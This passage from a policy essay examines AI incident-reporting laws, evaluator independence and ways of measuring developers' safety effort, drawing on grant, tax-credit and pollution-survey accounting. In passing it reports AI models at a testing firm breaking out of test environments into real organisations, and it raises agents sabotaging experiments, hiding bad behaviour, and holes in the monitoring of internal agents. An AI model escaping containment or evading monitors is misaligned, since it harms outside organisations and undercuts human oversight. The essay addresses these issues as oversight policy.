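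Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the competing House bill, the FRONTIER Act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) also provides for independent verification organisations and defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Its list of reportable incidents is broader than California's. According to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*, three of the four kinds of incident, including any loss of control of a model, require no harm. The post says developers would have 72 hours to report, while National Law Review gives 24 hours. The post's writer, who is not a lawyer, reads the bill as covering every model that breaks out of its test environment. It is less clear whether the bill would cover the models at Irregular, because they went through a connection that people had left open.

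### Two reports or none

Requiring both the developer and the evaluator to report would produce duplicates, but it could also greatly reduce omissions. Suppose both must report the same incidents, and the developer reports 80 per cent of them while the evaluator independently reports 70 per cent. Only 6 per cent (0.2 × 0.3) would then go unreported.

That gain disappears if each company relaxes because the other also has to report. If the developer's share falls to 50 per cent and the evaluator's to 40 per cent, they will both miss 30 per cent (0.5 × 0.6), more than the 20 per cent the developer would have missed alone. These figures are invented, but the inspector who thought defect reports were the vendor's job reasoned the same way.

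The nuclear case suggests how to limit duplicate reports safely. One filed report can replace another with little harm if it contains the same facts. The mistake in 1991 was to treat a decision not to report under one rule as also deciding whether a report was due under another. An AI law could let an evaluator skip its own report once it has a copy of the developer's report and a receipt from the state. If the developer decides that an event is not reportable, the evaluator would still have to decide for itself.

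Two accounts of an event can also be more useful than one, particularly when they differ. Irregular argued that the public disclosures all referred to one underlying issue and were "not materially separate incidents". Anthropic counted three incidents at three organisations. Both can be true if Irregular was counting causes and Anthropic was counting affected organisations, but an official who had only Irregular's account would not know to ask about the other two organisations. A reporting form should have fields for both the number of underlying causes and the number of organisations affected.

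### Evaluators who need their clients

An evaluator that reports a client to the government risks losing the client. Irregular's conduct in August shows how much a testing firm may defer to its customers even without a duty to report them. Early that month, it declined to tell The Record whether the problem had affected anyone besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. It later said it had told the relevant developers, including Google, in late July.

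Irregular said in its August post that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers". A reader would reasonably have concluded that every affected customer had already commented, but Google did not comment publicly until 18 September. The phrase may have been careless, since the post elsewhere refers only to "some of the relevant parties". In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward also objected that the post contained no dates and nothing an outsider could check.

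The same article contrasts Irregular with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that found unsanctioned activity in its own tests that summer. The institute named the models, counted the incidents, said when it had detected them and promised an independent review. It does not depend on developers' fees, which probably made it easier to be open. But this is one comparison between two organisations, and Irregular may also have been bound by confidentiality agreements or worried about being sued.

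A legal duty to report would help an evaluator that wants to do so, because the evaluator could tell its client that it had no choice, and every competitor would have to report too. The duty would also help the evaluator's staff, who lack SB 53's whistleblower protections when they work as contractors. CSIS found whistleblower protections in most of the frameworks it compared, but not in New York's.

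If outside evaluators have a duty to report, developers might use them less. A company worried about reports could give evaluators less access, choose firms known for finding little, or move the riskiest tests in-house. SB 53 sets no minimum amount of outside assessment, so an evaluator's duty to report works best alongside a duty for developers to hire an evaluator, which Anthropic's draft includes.

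The draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. That would rule out a bonus for a clean assessment, but the published summaries mention no limit on switching to another evaluator the next year. An evaluator that earns 40 per cent of its revenue from one developer could report an imminent risk, receive its full fee and still risk going out of business when the contract ends. Longer fixed terms would reduce the pressure to please the developer, as would requiring developers to explain to the Commerce Department why they had replaced an evaluator. The FRONTIER Act would instead have Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, check every year whether the firms that assess AI developers are still independent of them.

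## Why safety work is hard to separate from other AI work

A developer can list incidents because they are separate events. To report how much it does for safety, it would have to decide which people, hours, computing power or money went to safety, and then count them. The state laws avoid this problem by requiring descriptions of assessments and safeguards but no figures for effort. OpenAI once promised a fixed share of its computing power to safety research, and outside groups ask developers how many people they have working on it, but both efforts had problems with definitions.

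### Five hard cases

Safety work can be defined by purpose, activity or effect, and these definitions often classify the same work differently. A definition by purpose counts work done mainly to find, reduce or contain the dangers of AI models. A definition by activity counts the tasks on an agreed list, whoever does them and for whatever reason. A definition by effect counts whatever makes harm less likely or less severe than it would otherwise have been.

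Training a model to follow instructions is perhaps the hardest case. After a model has learned from large amounts of text, developers train it further to answer as people want, partly by having people rate its answers. A model that follows instructions can be told to refuse requests for help with weapons. It is also a much better product, so a company would do most of this training even if nobody worried about danger. Most of the work is therefore product development if classified by purpose, but it may well count as safety work if classified by activity. The questionnaire behind the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades AI companies, gives this kind of training as an example of "immediate product safety". The training could make a model safer or more dangerous, since a more obedient model is also more useful to attackers who get past its refusals. In 2025 OpenAI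 withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users too much, and it could reasonably have logged the engineers' time as either safety work or product repair.

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Two of them may use the same method, one to look for hidden deception and the other to find out why the model gets arithmetic wrong. An activity test counts both as safety work, while a purpose test counts only the first. Some of the experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) doubted the effect of such research because "detection is not prevention". That objection seems too strict when a discovery leads to a repair, but then the people who make the repair deserve part of the credit.

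Tests for dangerous capabilities easily count as safety work when classified by purpose or activity. But a test makes a model safer only if someone acts on the result, for example by delaying a release or adding a filter. The tests at Irregular even did some harm while they were running, because the models broke into real organisations. A developer judging a test by its effect would have to wait to see what came of it, possibly until long after the report was due.

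The safety effect of security engineering is clearer than its purpose. Stopping thieves from copying a model's weights may prevent more harm than most research does, but a company would guard its weights anyway because they are valuable. A stricter purpose test would count only the extra work done for safety. If a company would have hired 40 security engineers to protect its trade secrets and hires 55 because it also fears misuse of stolen weights, 15 count. But nobody can observe how many engineers the company would have hired without that fear, so the company could claim 20 and count 35.

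Lists of activities don't settle what counts as safety work either. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey question about safety teams does not include security among its examples, but when Meta answered the survey in 2026, it named its AI Security Team alongside the team responsible for preparedness, red-teaming (attacking one's own systems to find weaknesses) and alignment.

Abuse monitoring in a product similarly mixes safety work with other work. The people who watch a coding tool for attackers also catch spammers and customers who share paid accounts. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI is taking over AI research, including the number of researchers in each team. This count would leave out staff who build products on top of existing models, but the paper gives the "trust and safety team" as an example of a team to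 count. An engineer who builds the coding tool's abuse filter could fit either description.

For a mandatory report, the activity test is the most practical of the three. An inspector can check whether a team ran a test or built a filter, but can't easily check why, and the effect on risk may not be known for years. But managers will learn to describe ordinary work using the terms on the list, so regulators would have to define each activity narrowly and say how to treat tasks that serve two purposes.

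### A laboratory with 1,000 researchers

Even with an agreed definition of safety work, a developer would have to choose what to count. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers, of whom 60 work full-time in a safety team and 300 others spend a fifth of their time on safety. It spends $500 million a year on researchers, all paid the same, and $2 billion on computing power for research. Safety experiments and tests for dangerous capabilities use 5 per cent of that computing power, and training models to follow instructions uses another 20 per cent.

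| What the laboratory counts | Calculation | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the safety team | 60 of 1,000 | 6% |
| Working time | 60 + (300 × 0.2) = 120 of 1,000 | 12% |
| Anyone who contributes | 60 + 300 = 360 of 1,000 | 36% |
| Computing power, without instruction training | 5 of 100 | 5% |
| Computing power, with instruction training | 5 + 20 = 25 of 100 | 25% |
| Spending, without instruction training | $60m + $100m = $160m of $2.5bn | 6.4% |

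The laboratory could honestly publish any of these figures. If it wanted to look good, it would say that more than a third of its researchers contribute to safety, and a critic would reply that only 6 per cent are in the safety team.

Headcount figures can also change when the amount of safety work does not. Suppose the laboratory moves 60 of its part-time contributors into the safety team and the other 240 stop doing safety work. Safety work still takes up 12 per cent of working time, but the safety team doubles to 12 per cent of researchers, and the share of researchers who contribute falls from 36 to 12 per cent. Working time is therefore the best of the three measures for tracking the laboratory over several years.

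Working time is also the hardest of these to measure. If the 300 part-time contributors give a tenth of their time, the share is 9 per cent, and if they give three tenths, it is 15 per cent. Chan and colleagues suggest measuring working time with software that uses AI to classify what is on researchers' screens. Their categories include writing code, designing experiments and reviewing the output of AI systems, but not safety. A researcher debugging a test of knowledge about biological weapons would look much like one debugging a test of mathematics, so the software would need data on which project the code belonged to. Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that staff may have privacy concerns about being tracked.

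Computing power is easier to measure, because it costs so much that developers probably track it closely already, but separating safety uses from other uses is difficult. Chan and colleagues would divide computing power among stages such as early training, later training, evaluation, experiments and use by customers. Their evaluation category would include tests of mathematics as well as tests of dangerous capabilities. A single training run might also produce a model that the safety team studies and the product team sells.

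### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that nobody told the team how to calculate that share. One of Kahn's sources listed several possible meanings: 20 per cent a year for four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent a year for three years with most of the commitment in the fourth.

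These readings imply very different amounts of computing power. If OpenAI had secured 10,000 chips by July 2023, the team would get 2,000 chips throughout the four years on the first reading, or 8,000 chip-years. At 5 per cent a year it would get 500 chips, or 2,000 chip-years. If most of the computing power came in the fourth year, the team might have only 100 chips in the first year and still be on schedule. The promise also applied only to what the company had secured "to date", so if OpenAI later had 100,000 chips, 2,000 would be only 2 per cent of its computing power.

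About half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20 per cent and that executives repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. OpenAI did not respond to his questions. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote publicly after resigning in May 2024 that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". On the first reading, if the sources are right, OpenAI broke its promise within a year. But if most of the computing power was due in the fourth year, which began in July 2026, their account does not prove a breach.

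After Leike and his co-leader Ilya Sutskever resigned, OpenAI disbanded their team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other jobs in the company. A count of safety-team members would have dropped by about 25 even if they had all continued the same research. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, then described an approach that emphasized testing models under development much more than theoretical work on future ones. If those tests count as safety work, the company's total safety work could even have risen.

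A promise of this kind needs to specify which computing jobs count, what total the share is measured against, and how much is due each year. Someone outside the team's management should also be able to see the allocations. That would have been feasible at OpenAI, which reassessed its computing budget every quarter, according to Kahn.

A newer commitment has some of the same vagueness. In its answers to the institute's 2026 survey, OpenAI describes an initial $25 billion commitment by the OpenAI Foundation to health and "technical solutions to AI resilience". The Foundation promised in March 2026 to invest at least $1 billion of this within a year, with resilience as a core focus. Readers can't work out from OpenAI's answer how much the Foundation will spend on safety, because the answer doesn't divide the money between the two areas and because resilience includes industry standards and independent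 testing as well as safety research.

### Team names and published papers

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey asked companies roughly how many full-time-equivalent technical staff they had in teams that focus primarily on technical AI safety research, with each person counted once in their main team. That rule prevents double counting, but the laboratory with 1,000 researchers would report 60 staff and leave out half its safety work.

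OpenAI named two leaders and listed teams and projects, and Anthropic named several teams, but neither gave a headcount. The published table shows no answer from xAI or Google DeepMind. Only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a figure, 20 to 30 people, but it included its post-training team, which would normally do much of the work of teaching a model to follow instructions. Z.ai preferred not to describe what its teams do, so outsiders can't subtract the ordinary product work from that figure.

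Five of the nine companies in the 2026 edition returned the survey. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify what companies tell it, and that it is hard to distinguish a company that discloses little from one that does little. It also cannot assess how much companies spend on securing model weights, because they rarely disclose it. Outsiders can estimate some staff numbers from professional networking sites, as Chan and colleagues note, but they can't tell from a job title that someone spends a fifth of her time on safety.

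Published research is easier to see. The institute tracks whether companies publish work relevant to extreme risks, including interpretability and tests for dangerous capabilities. It starts from a list kept by the website AI Lab Watch, then adds newer research and companies the site doesn't cover. The choice of which topics to include can easily change which company leads. For example, one company might publish 30 papers, 20 of them on interpretability, while another publishes 15 on dangerous capabilities. The first company leads 30 to 15 if interpretability counts, but trails 10 to 15 if it doesn't.

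A count of papers also misses work that a company has good reason to keep private, such as the details of how it catches attackers, and it gives a short note the same weight as a year's research. The count is decent evidence that a company does some safety research but a poor measure of how much.

### When AI systems do the research

Measures based on people become less useful as AI agents do more of the research. Chan and colleagues expect that automation could eventually reduce the number of researchers, but that the number might first stay high or rise, because human work becomes more valuable while some tasks still need people. A safety team could therefore shrink either because less safety work is being done or because its tools have improved.

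Working time can also be a misleading measure, because AI may speed up some kinds of work more than others. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's disclosure that its staff became four times as productive on average with its Mythos Preview model. If researchers in the example laboratory gained that much on ordinary work but only twofold on safety, safety would still take 12 per cent of their time but account for only about 6 per cent of their output (24 units out of 376). Chan and colleagues think it plausible that AI speeds up safety work less, because progress on safety is harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide bad behaviour. They suggest asking staff in different teams how much AI speeds up their work. The answers would be subjective, but they would give a separate estimate for safety work.

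Checking the agents' work is also hard to classify. Researchers who used to write code may spend more and more of their time reviewing code written by AI systems. That could be safety work, since a reviewer might catch an agent sabotaging an experiment, but it is also ordinary quality control. In the laboratory of 1,000, work other than safety takes the equivalent of 880 full-time researchers. If a quarter of that time went on reviewing AI output and the laboratory called it safety work, its safety share would rise from 12 to 34 per cent. Developers should report review time separately.

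Money can combine people and machines in one figure. Chan and colleagues propose reporting the "capital share" of research spending:

capital share = computing costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100.

The example laboratory spends $2 billion of its $2.5 billion, or 80 per cent, on computing power. A high figure may mean that AI systems are replacing researchers, or only that chips have become more expensive or training runs larger. It also means that the safety share of spending depends mostly on how the laboratory classifies its computing power, including whether it counts instruction training as safety work.

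In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1 per cent in February. Humans still supervise the work that Claude leads. Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to make the ratings. This makes it practical to rate a large amount of work, but a model could share the biases of the system it is rating. The figure would be more credible if people outside the company checked a random sample of the ratings.

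One company-wide percentage also cannot show whether AI is leading the safety research. If safety made up a tenth of the work, an overall figure of 26 per cent could mean that Claude led 8 per cent of safety work and 28 per cent of everything else, or 80 per cent of safety work and 20 per cent of everything else. In the first case, the company might be falling behind on safety; in the second, it might be relying on AI to check AI.

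*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) makes the different criticism that none of the measures Anthropic has published shows whether staff still understand the research. It also objects that the measures Chan and colleagues propose don't clearly define when automation becomes excessive. Measures of safety effort have the same problem, because nobody has established whether 12 per cent of working time, for example, is enough. A regulator could use such a figure to follow a trend or prompt questions, but hardly as a pass mark.

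### Whether to report effort or results

One response to these difficulties would be to leave effort out and report only tests, safeguards and their results. A hospital that uses a model cares much more about whether the model's filters work than about how many people built them. A rule that rewarded effort might also penalise a laboratory for finding a cheaper way to do the same tests.

Test results can reveal weaknesses that counts of staff or hours would not. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents, and he found several new vulnerabilities, as Charnock and colleagues recount. Government testers in Britain and the United States also found ways around OpenAI's and Anthropic's filters, which the companies then strengthened.

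Much of what companies write about their safeguards is too vague to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, and companies often promised to develop safeguards later without specifying them. The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard for a young industry. Stelling and colleagues also warn that they scored written commitments, which may differ from what a company does.

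Safety test scores can improve without any safety work. For example, one set of benchmarks in the Future of Life Institute's index tests, among other things, whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A model might get better at this simply by becoming more capable. Suppose earlier models gained 4 points on a safety test for every 10 points on tests of general ability. If a new model gains 20 points in general ability and 8 in safety, the safety gain is exactly what the earlier trend predicts. A developer that reports only the 8 points will seem to have achieved something for safety, so it should publish the general scores beside them.

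A reassuring test result also means little unless the developer says how much effort went into the test. Suppose two developers report that their models could not help anyone make a dangerous virus. At one, three biologists spent six weeks trying to get the model to help, with its filters switched off. At the other, an engineer ran a standard set of questions over two days. Both reports may be true, but the second gives little reassurance because the testing was so limited.

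Commercial secrecy is as serious an objection to reporting safety effort as to disclosing internal use of models. Chan and colleagues rate a breakdown of computing power as highly sensitive, and suggest that governments collect such figures confidentially and perhaps publish only industry totals. That would protect the companies but prevent the public from comparing them.

The best compromise is probably for developers to report, with the result of each important test, how many people worked on it, for how long, with how much computing power and with which safeguards switched off. Nobody would need to define safety work in general, and the figures would reveal little about a company's overall strategy. Companies also seem more willing to answer such narrow questions. OpenAI gave the Future of Life Institute no staff numbers in 2025, but it did say the longest continuous access it had given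 an outside tester before a release was more than two weeks. Google DeepMind's answer to the same question was more than three weeks.

This method would not cover work that serves many tests, such as interpretability research, the security of the model weights or the software that runs all the tests. To include this work, a developer would need a rule for deciding how much of each shared cost to count as safety.

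## How tax, research funding and environmental statistics divide mixed work

Universities with federal grants, companies that claim the US research tax credit and factories in a government survey of pollution costs have had to divide shared costs of this kind. Universities split each person's pay according to how that person's work is divided. The tax credit uses a threshold, so a project that is mostly qualifying research counts in full. Factories in the survey were asked to report the extra cost of protecting the environment. Depending on which rule it used, the laboratory with 1,000 researchers could report anything from zero to 15 per cent for the same safety work.

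### A professor's salary

A professor may teach, run experiments on a federal grant and sit on committees in the same week, but the university can charge the grant only for the share of her salary that covers work on it. The federal rule, eCFR's *§ 200.430 Compensation—personal services*, requires the university to keep records that accurately reflect her work. The records must cover everything the university pays her for, totalling no more than 100 per cent, and can show the split as percentages instead of hours.

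Suppose she earns $150,000 and spends 50 per cent of her working time on teaching, 30 per cent on the grant and 20 per cent on administration. The grant pays $45,000 of her salary whether she works 40 hours a week, with 12 on the grant, or 60 hours, with 18 on the grant.

The shares of a researcher's salary charged to different grants cannot total more than 100 per cent. If a university charges 60 per cent to one grant and 50 per cent to another, anyone who sees both charges knows that at least one is wrong. If an AI developer reported only its safety hours, this check would not work, because its product teams could claim the same hours in another document. An AI rule should therefore require developers to report how their researchers divide all their time.

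The university may charge the grant provisionally from an estimate made before the work, but it must record significant changes promptly, review the charges afterwards and correct any that are wrong. If the professor planned to spend 30 per cent of the year on the grant and spent 20 per cent, the final charge falls from $45,000 to $30,000. The university can ignore fluctuations that last only a month or two if the split is reasonable over a longer period.

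The rule also does not require a precise assessment of teaching, research, service and administration, because these are often "inextricably intermingled" at universities. This is sensible, since a professor who discusses an experiment with a graduate student is teaching and doing research at once. But it also makes the percentages hard to dispute. An auditor can show that a university never reviewed its charges much more easily than that 30 per cent should have been 25.

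Universities no longer have to use effort reports, on which staff state how they divided their time, or have someone certify them, according to COGR's *Guide to 2 CFR 200.430*, written for an association of research universities. They may still do so, and the government can still demand certified activity reports if a university's records fall short of the standard.

Under this rule, the laboratory's 60 full-time safety researchers and 300 part-time contributors together do as much safety work as 120 full-time people, so it would count $60 million of its $500 million in pay, or 12 per cent. The rule covers only pay, so it would exclude the $2 billion that the laboratory spends on computing power.

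### The research tax credit

Section 41 of the US tax code gives companies a credit worth 20 per cent of their qualifying research expenses above a base amount. To qualify, "substantially all" of the research on a product must belong to a process of experimentation, in which the company identifies an uncertainty and tests one or more ways of resolving it. Regulations set the threshold at 80 per cent:

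experimentation share = research that belongs to a process of experimentation ÷ all eligible research on the product.

If a company spends $10 million on eligible research for a new pump and $8 million of that goes on experimentation, the whole $10 million passes this test. If only $7.9 million goes on experimentation, the pump fails, but the company can apply the test to a smaller part of the pump under the shrinking-back rule. Suppose the valve accounts for $3 million of the research, including $2.7 million of experimentation. The valve passes at 90 per cent, but spending $100,000 less on experimentation has reduced the company's qualifying expenses from $10 million to $3 million.

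In *Little Sandy Coal Company v. Commissioner* (2023), the owner of an Indiana shipyard lost its claim because it could not document this share. The company had claimed the credit for eleven vessels, all of kinds the shipyard had never built before. The two sides agreed to treat a tanker barge and a dry dock as representative. The appeals court reviewed the evidence in detail in its opinion, which is reproduced in Tax Notes' *Seventh Circuit Affirms Denial of Shipbuilder's Research Credits* (2023).

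The company claimed $609,276 for the wages of engineers, managers and draughtsmen. It had multiplied each person's pay by an estimate of the share of time they spent on research. A technician testified that 60 per cent was reasonable for the lead engineer, but the engineer also managed payrolls, dealt with clients and prepared bids, and the company had no records of how long each task took. It also had not divided the $609,276 among the eleven vessels, so the judges could not calculate any one vessel's share.

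The Tax Court, which heard the case first, tried an assumption that was generous on this point. It treated all $609,276 as experimentation on the tanker. It then compared that sum with the total after adding the tanker's production wages, none of which it treated as experimentation:

$609,276 ÷ ($609,276 + $2,505,491) = 19.6%.

The appeals court disagreed with part of this method, because building a prototype can belong to an experiment if the builder uses it to test alternatives. The company still lost because it had not shown which production work was done to test alternatives.

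The company also argued that the vessels were mostly new. In an earlier case, a federal court in Texas had relied on novelty when it accepted claims for two of a shipbuilder's six vessels. The appeals court rejected that approach because the legal test is based on research activities, and a new ship can involve a lot of routine work. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it counted a whole project as safety work because it called the model "designed for safety".

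Parts of the vessels might well have qualified. The dry dock's outboard side plate, for example, went through five design revisions. But the company had claimed whole vessels and lacked detailed records for their parts, so it could not use the shrinking-back rule. Courts can estimate a company's qualifying expenses, but only after the company has proved that qualifying research took place.

DLA Piper expects the ruling to encourage the tax authority to keep demanding detailed records (*What's Enough?*, 2023). The case shows that a company can do some real research and still receive nothing because its records are poor, though one lawsuit can't show how many other claims are inflated.

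Under an 80 per cent rule for safety work, the laboratory could report different figures depending on how it divided its work. If it treated the whole laboratory as one project, it would report no safety work, because safety takes only 12 per cent of its working time. If it shrank the project back to the safety team, it would count 60 researchers, or 6 per cent. With good records of the part-time contributors' separate safety tasks, it could add the equivalent of another 60 researchers and reach 12 per cent.

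The laboratory could also mix other research into its safety projects until safety work made up only just 80 per cent of them. The equivalent of 30 people's other research would then count as safety work alongside the 120 people's actual safety work (120 ÷ 0.8 = 150), and the laboratory would report 15 per cent.

### Filters and cleaner factories

From 1973 to 1994, the US Census Bureau ran the Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditures (PACE) survey almost every year, asking manufacturers what they spent on controlling pollution. The cost of a filter at the end of a pipe is fairly easy to count, because the factory buys it separately and it has no other use. Spending on a cleaner process is much harder to isolate, since the same new machine may cut pollution, save fuel and raise output. *PACE Survey*, a 2004 review by Ross, Gallaher and colleagues, explains that pollution prevention is often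 an inseparable part of a larger project whose environmental cost nobody tracks.

The U.S. Census Bureau's *2005 Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditures (PACE) Survey Guidelines* (2006) gave factories two main rules for separating environmental spending from other spending. Factories were to include spending only if its primary purpose was to reduce pollution, and to report only the extra cost. In one example, a factory spends $8 million upgrading an industrial dryer. It leaves out $1.8 million for a device that separates the dried material from the air, because the dryer needs the device anyway, and reports the remaining $6.2 million, which paid for a filter and a stack installed to meet air-quality standards.

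In another example, a factory buys 1,000 tons of low-sulphur coal at $30 a ton when ordinary coal costs $20. It reports the $10,000 difference and leaves out the other $20,000. This is easy to calculate because ordinary coal has a known price. A new machine has no such obvious comparison if, without environmental rules, the factory would have bought a different one or none.

These rules exclude many activities that help the environment, such as recycling for profit or using a raw material that both pollutes less and costs less. On the same principle, a training method that made a model both safer and cheaper to run would not count as safety work. Such exclusions make sense for a survey used mainly to estimate the cost of regulation, but they would understate how much safety work a developer does.

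### How accurate the factories' answers were

Gallaher, Morgan and Shadbegian (2008), in *Redesign of the 2005 Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditure Survey*, describe a direct check on such answers. Eighteen volunteer plants filled in a trial form, and engineers and economists from the research institute RTI then visited each plant to make their own estimates. The plants reported about $157 million in capital spending, compared with RTI's estimate of $161 million, and about $46 million in operating costs, compared with RTI's estimate of $61 million.

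Most of the second gap came from two electric utilities that left out the electricity used by their pollution equipment because they could not measure it. Without those two, the plants' figure was 34 per cent higher than RTI's. RTI's estimates covered only about three-quarters of the reported costs, and RTI expected them to be somewhat low because standard cost manuals do not allow for oversized equipment or awkward sites. That could explain part of the 34 per cent difference.

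The plants' staff also struggled to identify the purpose of some spending. One plant had bought more accurate spray guns, which saved money and reduced fumes by using less coating. Its staff did not know which benefit had prompted the purchase. Head offices typically made the investment decisions, so the person filling in the form sometimes could not easily tell why they were made. The same problem could arise at an AI developer if executives approved a monitoring system without recording why.

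A larger trial produced some implausible answers. Becker and Shadbegian (2007), in *Issues and Challenges in Measuring Environmental Expenditures by U.S. Manufacturing*, analysed replies from 1,217 establishments, most in heavily polluting industries. About one in eight reported no operating costs for pollution control. Becker and Shadbegian suspected that some were untruthful, though several forms meant for power stations had evidently gone to company offices.

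Becker and Shadbegian also compared the answers of 444 plants with the same plants' answers for 1994. Operating costs had fallen by about a fifth after inflation, with much larger drops in contract work and in spending on water pollution and solid waste. The decline may have been real, but they thought the new form might have led plants to leave things out. They helped add longer lists of what to include and more examples.

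Ross and colleagues report that in earlier rounds, between 1988 and 1992, 57 per cent of the data fields were blank, and the published totals treated blanks as zeros. An AI reporting form should have separate boxes for "none" and "not known". Otherwise, a developer that never counted its contractors' safety work will look like one whose contractors did none.

The Census Bureau estimated that each survey form took eight hours on average to complete, so a full sample of about 20,400 factories would have needed about 163,000 hours, or roughly 80 people working for a year. The bureau had dropped the annual survey after the 1994 round for budget reasons. The government also ended a wider analysis, which had put national spending on pollution control at $122 billion in 1994, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Environmental Protection* (1997).

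The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then paid for a redesigned survey covering 1999, but it differed so much from the earlier ones that Ross and colleagues advised against comparing them. After the trials, another redesigned survey covered 2005 and found that manufacturers had spent $5.9 billion on capital and $20.7 billion on operating costs, according to WaterWorld's *New report on pollution reduction costs of U.S. manufacturers* (2008). Federal officials had approved the survey for 2005 to 2007. In June 2026 EPA's page on the survey still described the 2005 round, which suggests that no later round replaced it.

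### The laboratory under all three rules

The PACE rules exclude research and development, so applying them literally would give the laboratory a total of zero. If the laboratory borrowed only the method, it would count $60 million for its researchers' safety time and $100 million for the computing power used in safety experiments and tests. It spends another $400 million on computing power to train models to follow instructions, but it would count only the extra cost of making that training safer, because the training is mainly product development.

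To find that extra cost, the laboratory has to say what it would have spent without any concern for safety, which nobody outside the company can observe. If it says $360 million, it adds $40 million to its safety total, but if it says $300 million, it adds $100 million.

| Rule | What the laboratory counts | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research grants | All researchers' safety time | $60m | 12% of pay |
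| Tax credit, laboratory as one project | Nothing | $0 | 0% of pay |
| Tax credit, safety team only | 60 researchers | $30m | 6% of pay |
| Tax credit, projects mixed down to 80% safety | Equivalent of 150 researchers | $75m | 15% of pay |
| Pollution survey, $360m comparison | Safety time, safety computing and $40m of instruction training | $200m | 8% of research spending |
| Pollution survey, $300m comparison | Safety time, safety computing and $100m of instruction training | $260m | 10.4% of research spending |

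The grant rule produces the most stable result because it does not depend on how the laboratory groups its projects or what the laboratory would have done otherwise. But it does depend on the 300 part-time contributors' estimate that they spend a fifth of their time on safety.

### Estimates, timesheets and samples

Estimates take little time, but a manager who knows what figure the company would like can easily produce it. Timesheets take more time. If 1,000 researchers each spend five minutes a week on them for 48 weeks, they use 4,000 hours a year, about two people's full working time. Timesheets are also unreliable if researchers enter the planned percentages every Friday instead of the time they actually spent.

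State, local and tribal governments can use a third method for federal grants if the responsible agency approves. In random moment sampling, staff state what they are doing at randomly chosen times. Suppose the laboratory collects 2,000 such answers in a year, at two minutes each. That takes about 67 hours. If 240 answers describe safety work, the estimate is 12 per cent, with a margin of error of

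1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 2,000) ≈ 0.014,

or about 1.4 percentage points either way. For a team of 20, which would supply only about 40 answers, the margin would be about 10 points, so the method suits whole laboratories better than small teams.

Sampling also makes it harder to prepare an answer in advance, though a researcher can still describe ordinary debugging as safety work. The federal rule generally requires the sample to cover all relevant staff and the whole period. An AI rule would need the same condition, or a developer could sample only the month before a release, when safety testing is busiest.

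### Thresholds and proportions

A threshold saves work on clear cases, because nobody has to account for the last fifth of a project. But small changes near the threshold have large effects, which gives a company good reason to rearrange its projects or choose a measure that suits it.

Suppose a project has ten equally paid researchers, eight of them working on safety, who together cost $5 million a year. It also uses $20 million of computing power, half of it for safety. The project is 80 per cent safety by pay, which means it counts in full, but 56 per cent by total cost ($14 million of $25 million), which puts it below the threshold. The tax regulations let a company measure by cost or on another reasonable basis that it applies consistently. An AI rule with a threshold would have to set one measure for every developer.

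The tax credit needs a threshold because a product either qualifies or doesn't. A safety report can instead count the proportion of each project that is safety work. An extra hour of safety work then adds only an hour to the total, so the company gains nothing by mixing other work into its safety projects. However, someone has to divide every mixed project, including the easy ones.

### Fixed shares and actual costs

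A regulator could avoid many arguments by fixing shares in advance, for example by counting 25 per cent of all spending on instruction training as safety spending. A laboratory that spent $400 million on this training would then report $100 million, without having to estimate what it would have spent if it had ignored safety.

But a fixed share can't reveal a change in behaviour. If the safety part of the training actually costs $40 million and the laboratory drops it, total training costs fall to $360 million. The amount counted as safety falls by only 10 per cent, to $90 million, even though no safety work remains in the training. The laboratory could restore the original figure by spending another $40 million on ordinary product training.

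Fixed rates work better for costs that stay roughly proportional to the main cost. The Census Bureau's worked example for labour adds 35 per cent to salaries to cover benefits, so the factory does not have to trace each employee's health insurance. A developer could treat office space the same way. For instruction training and security, where the safety share is in dispute, the regulator should ask for actual costs and the reasoning behind any comparison.

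### One category or several

Counting all instruction training as safety work would raise safety's share of the laboratory's research spending from 6.4 to 22.4 per cent. If a report gives only one total, somebody has to decide how much of that training to include. If it lists safety research, safety tests and instruction training separately, readers can add up the figures that suit their purpose.

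Oil refineries spent heavily on making cleaner petrol, which reduced pollution from cars but not from the refineries, so these costs fell outside the pollution survey. The survey's designers did not plan to publish these costs, but they still gave refineries a box for them because they feared refineries would otherwise enter the money elsewhere on the form. An AI form could include a similar box for dual-purpose work and keep it out of the safety total.

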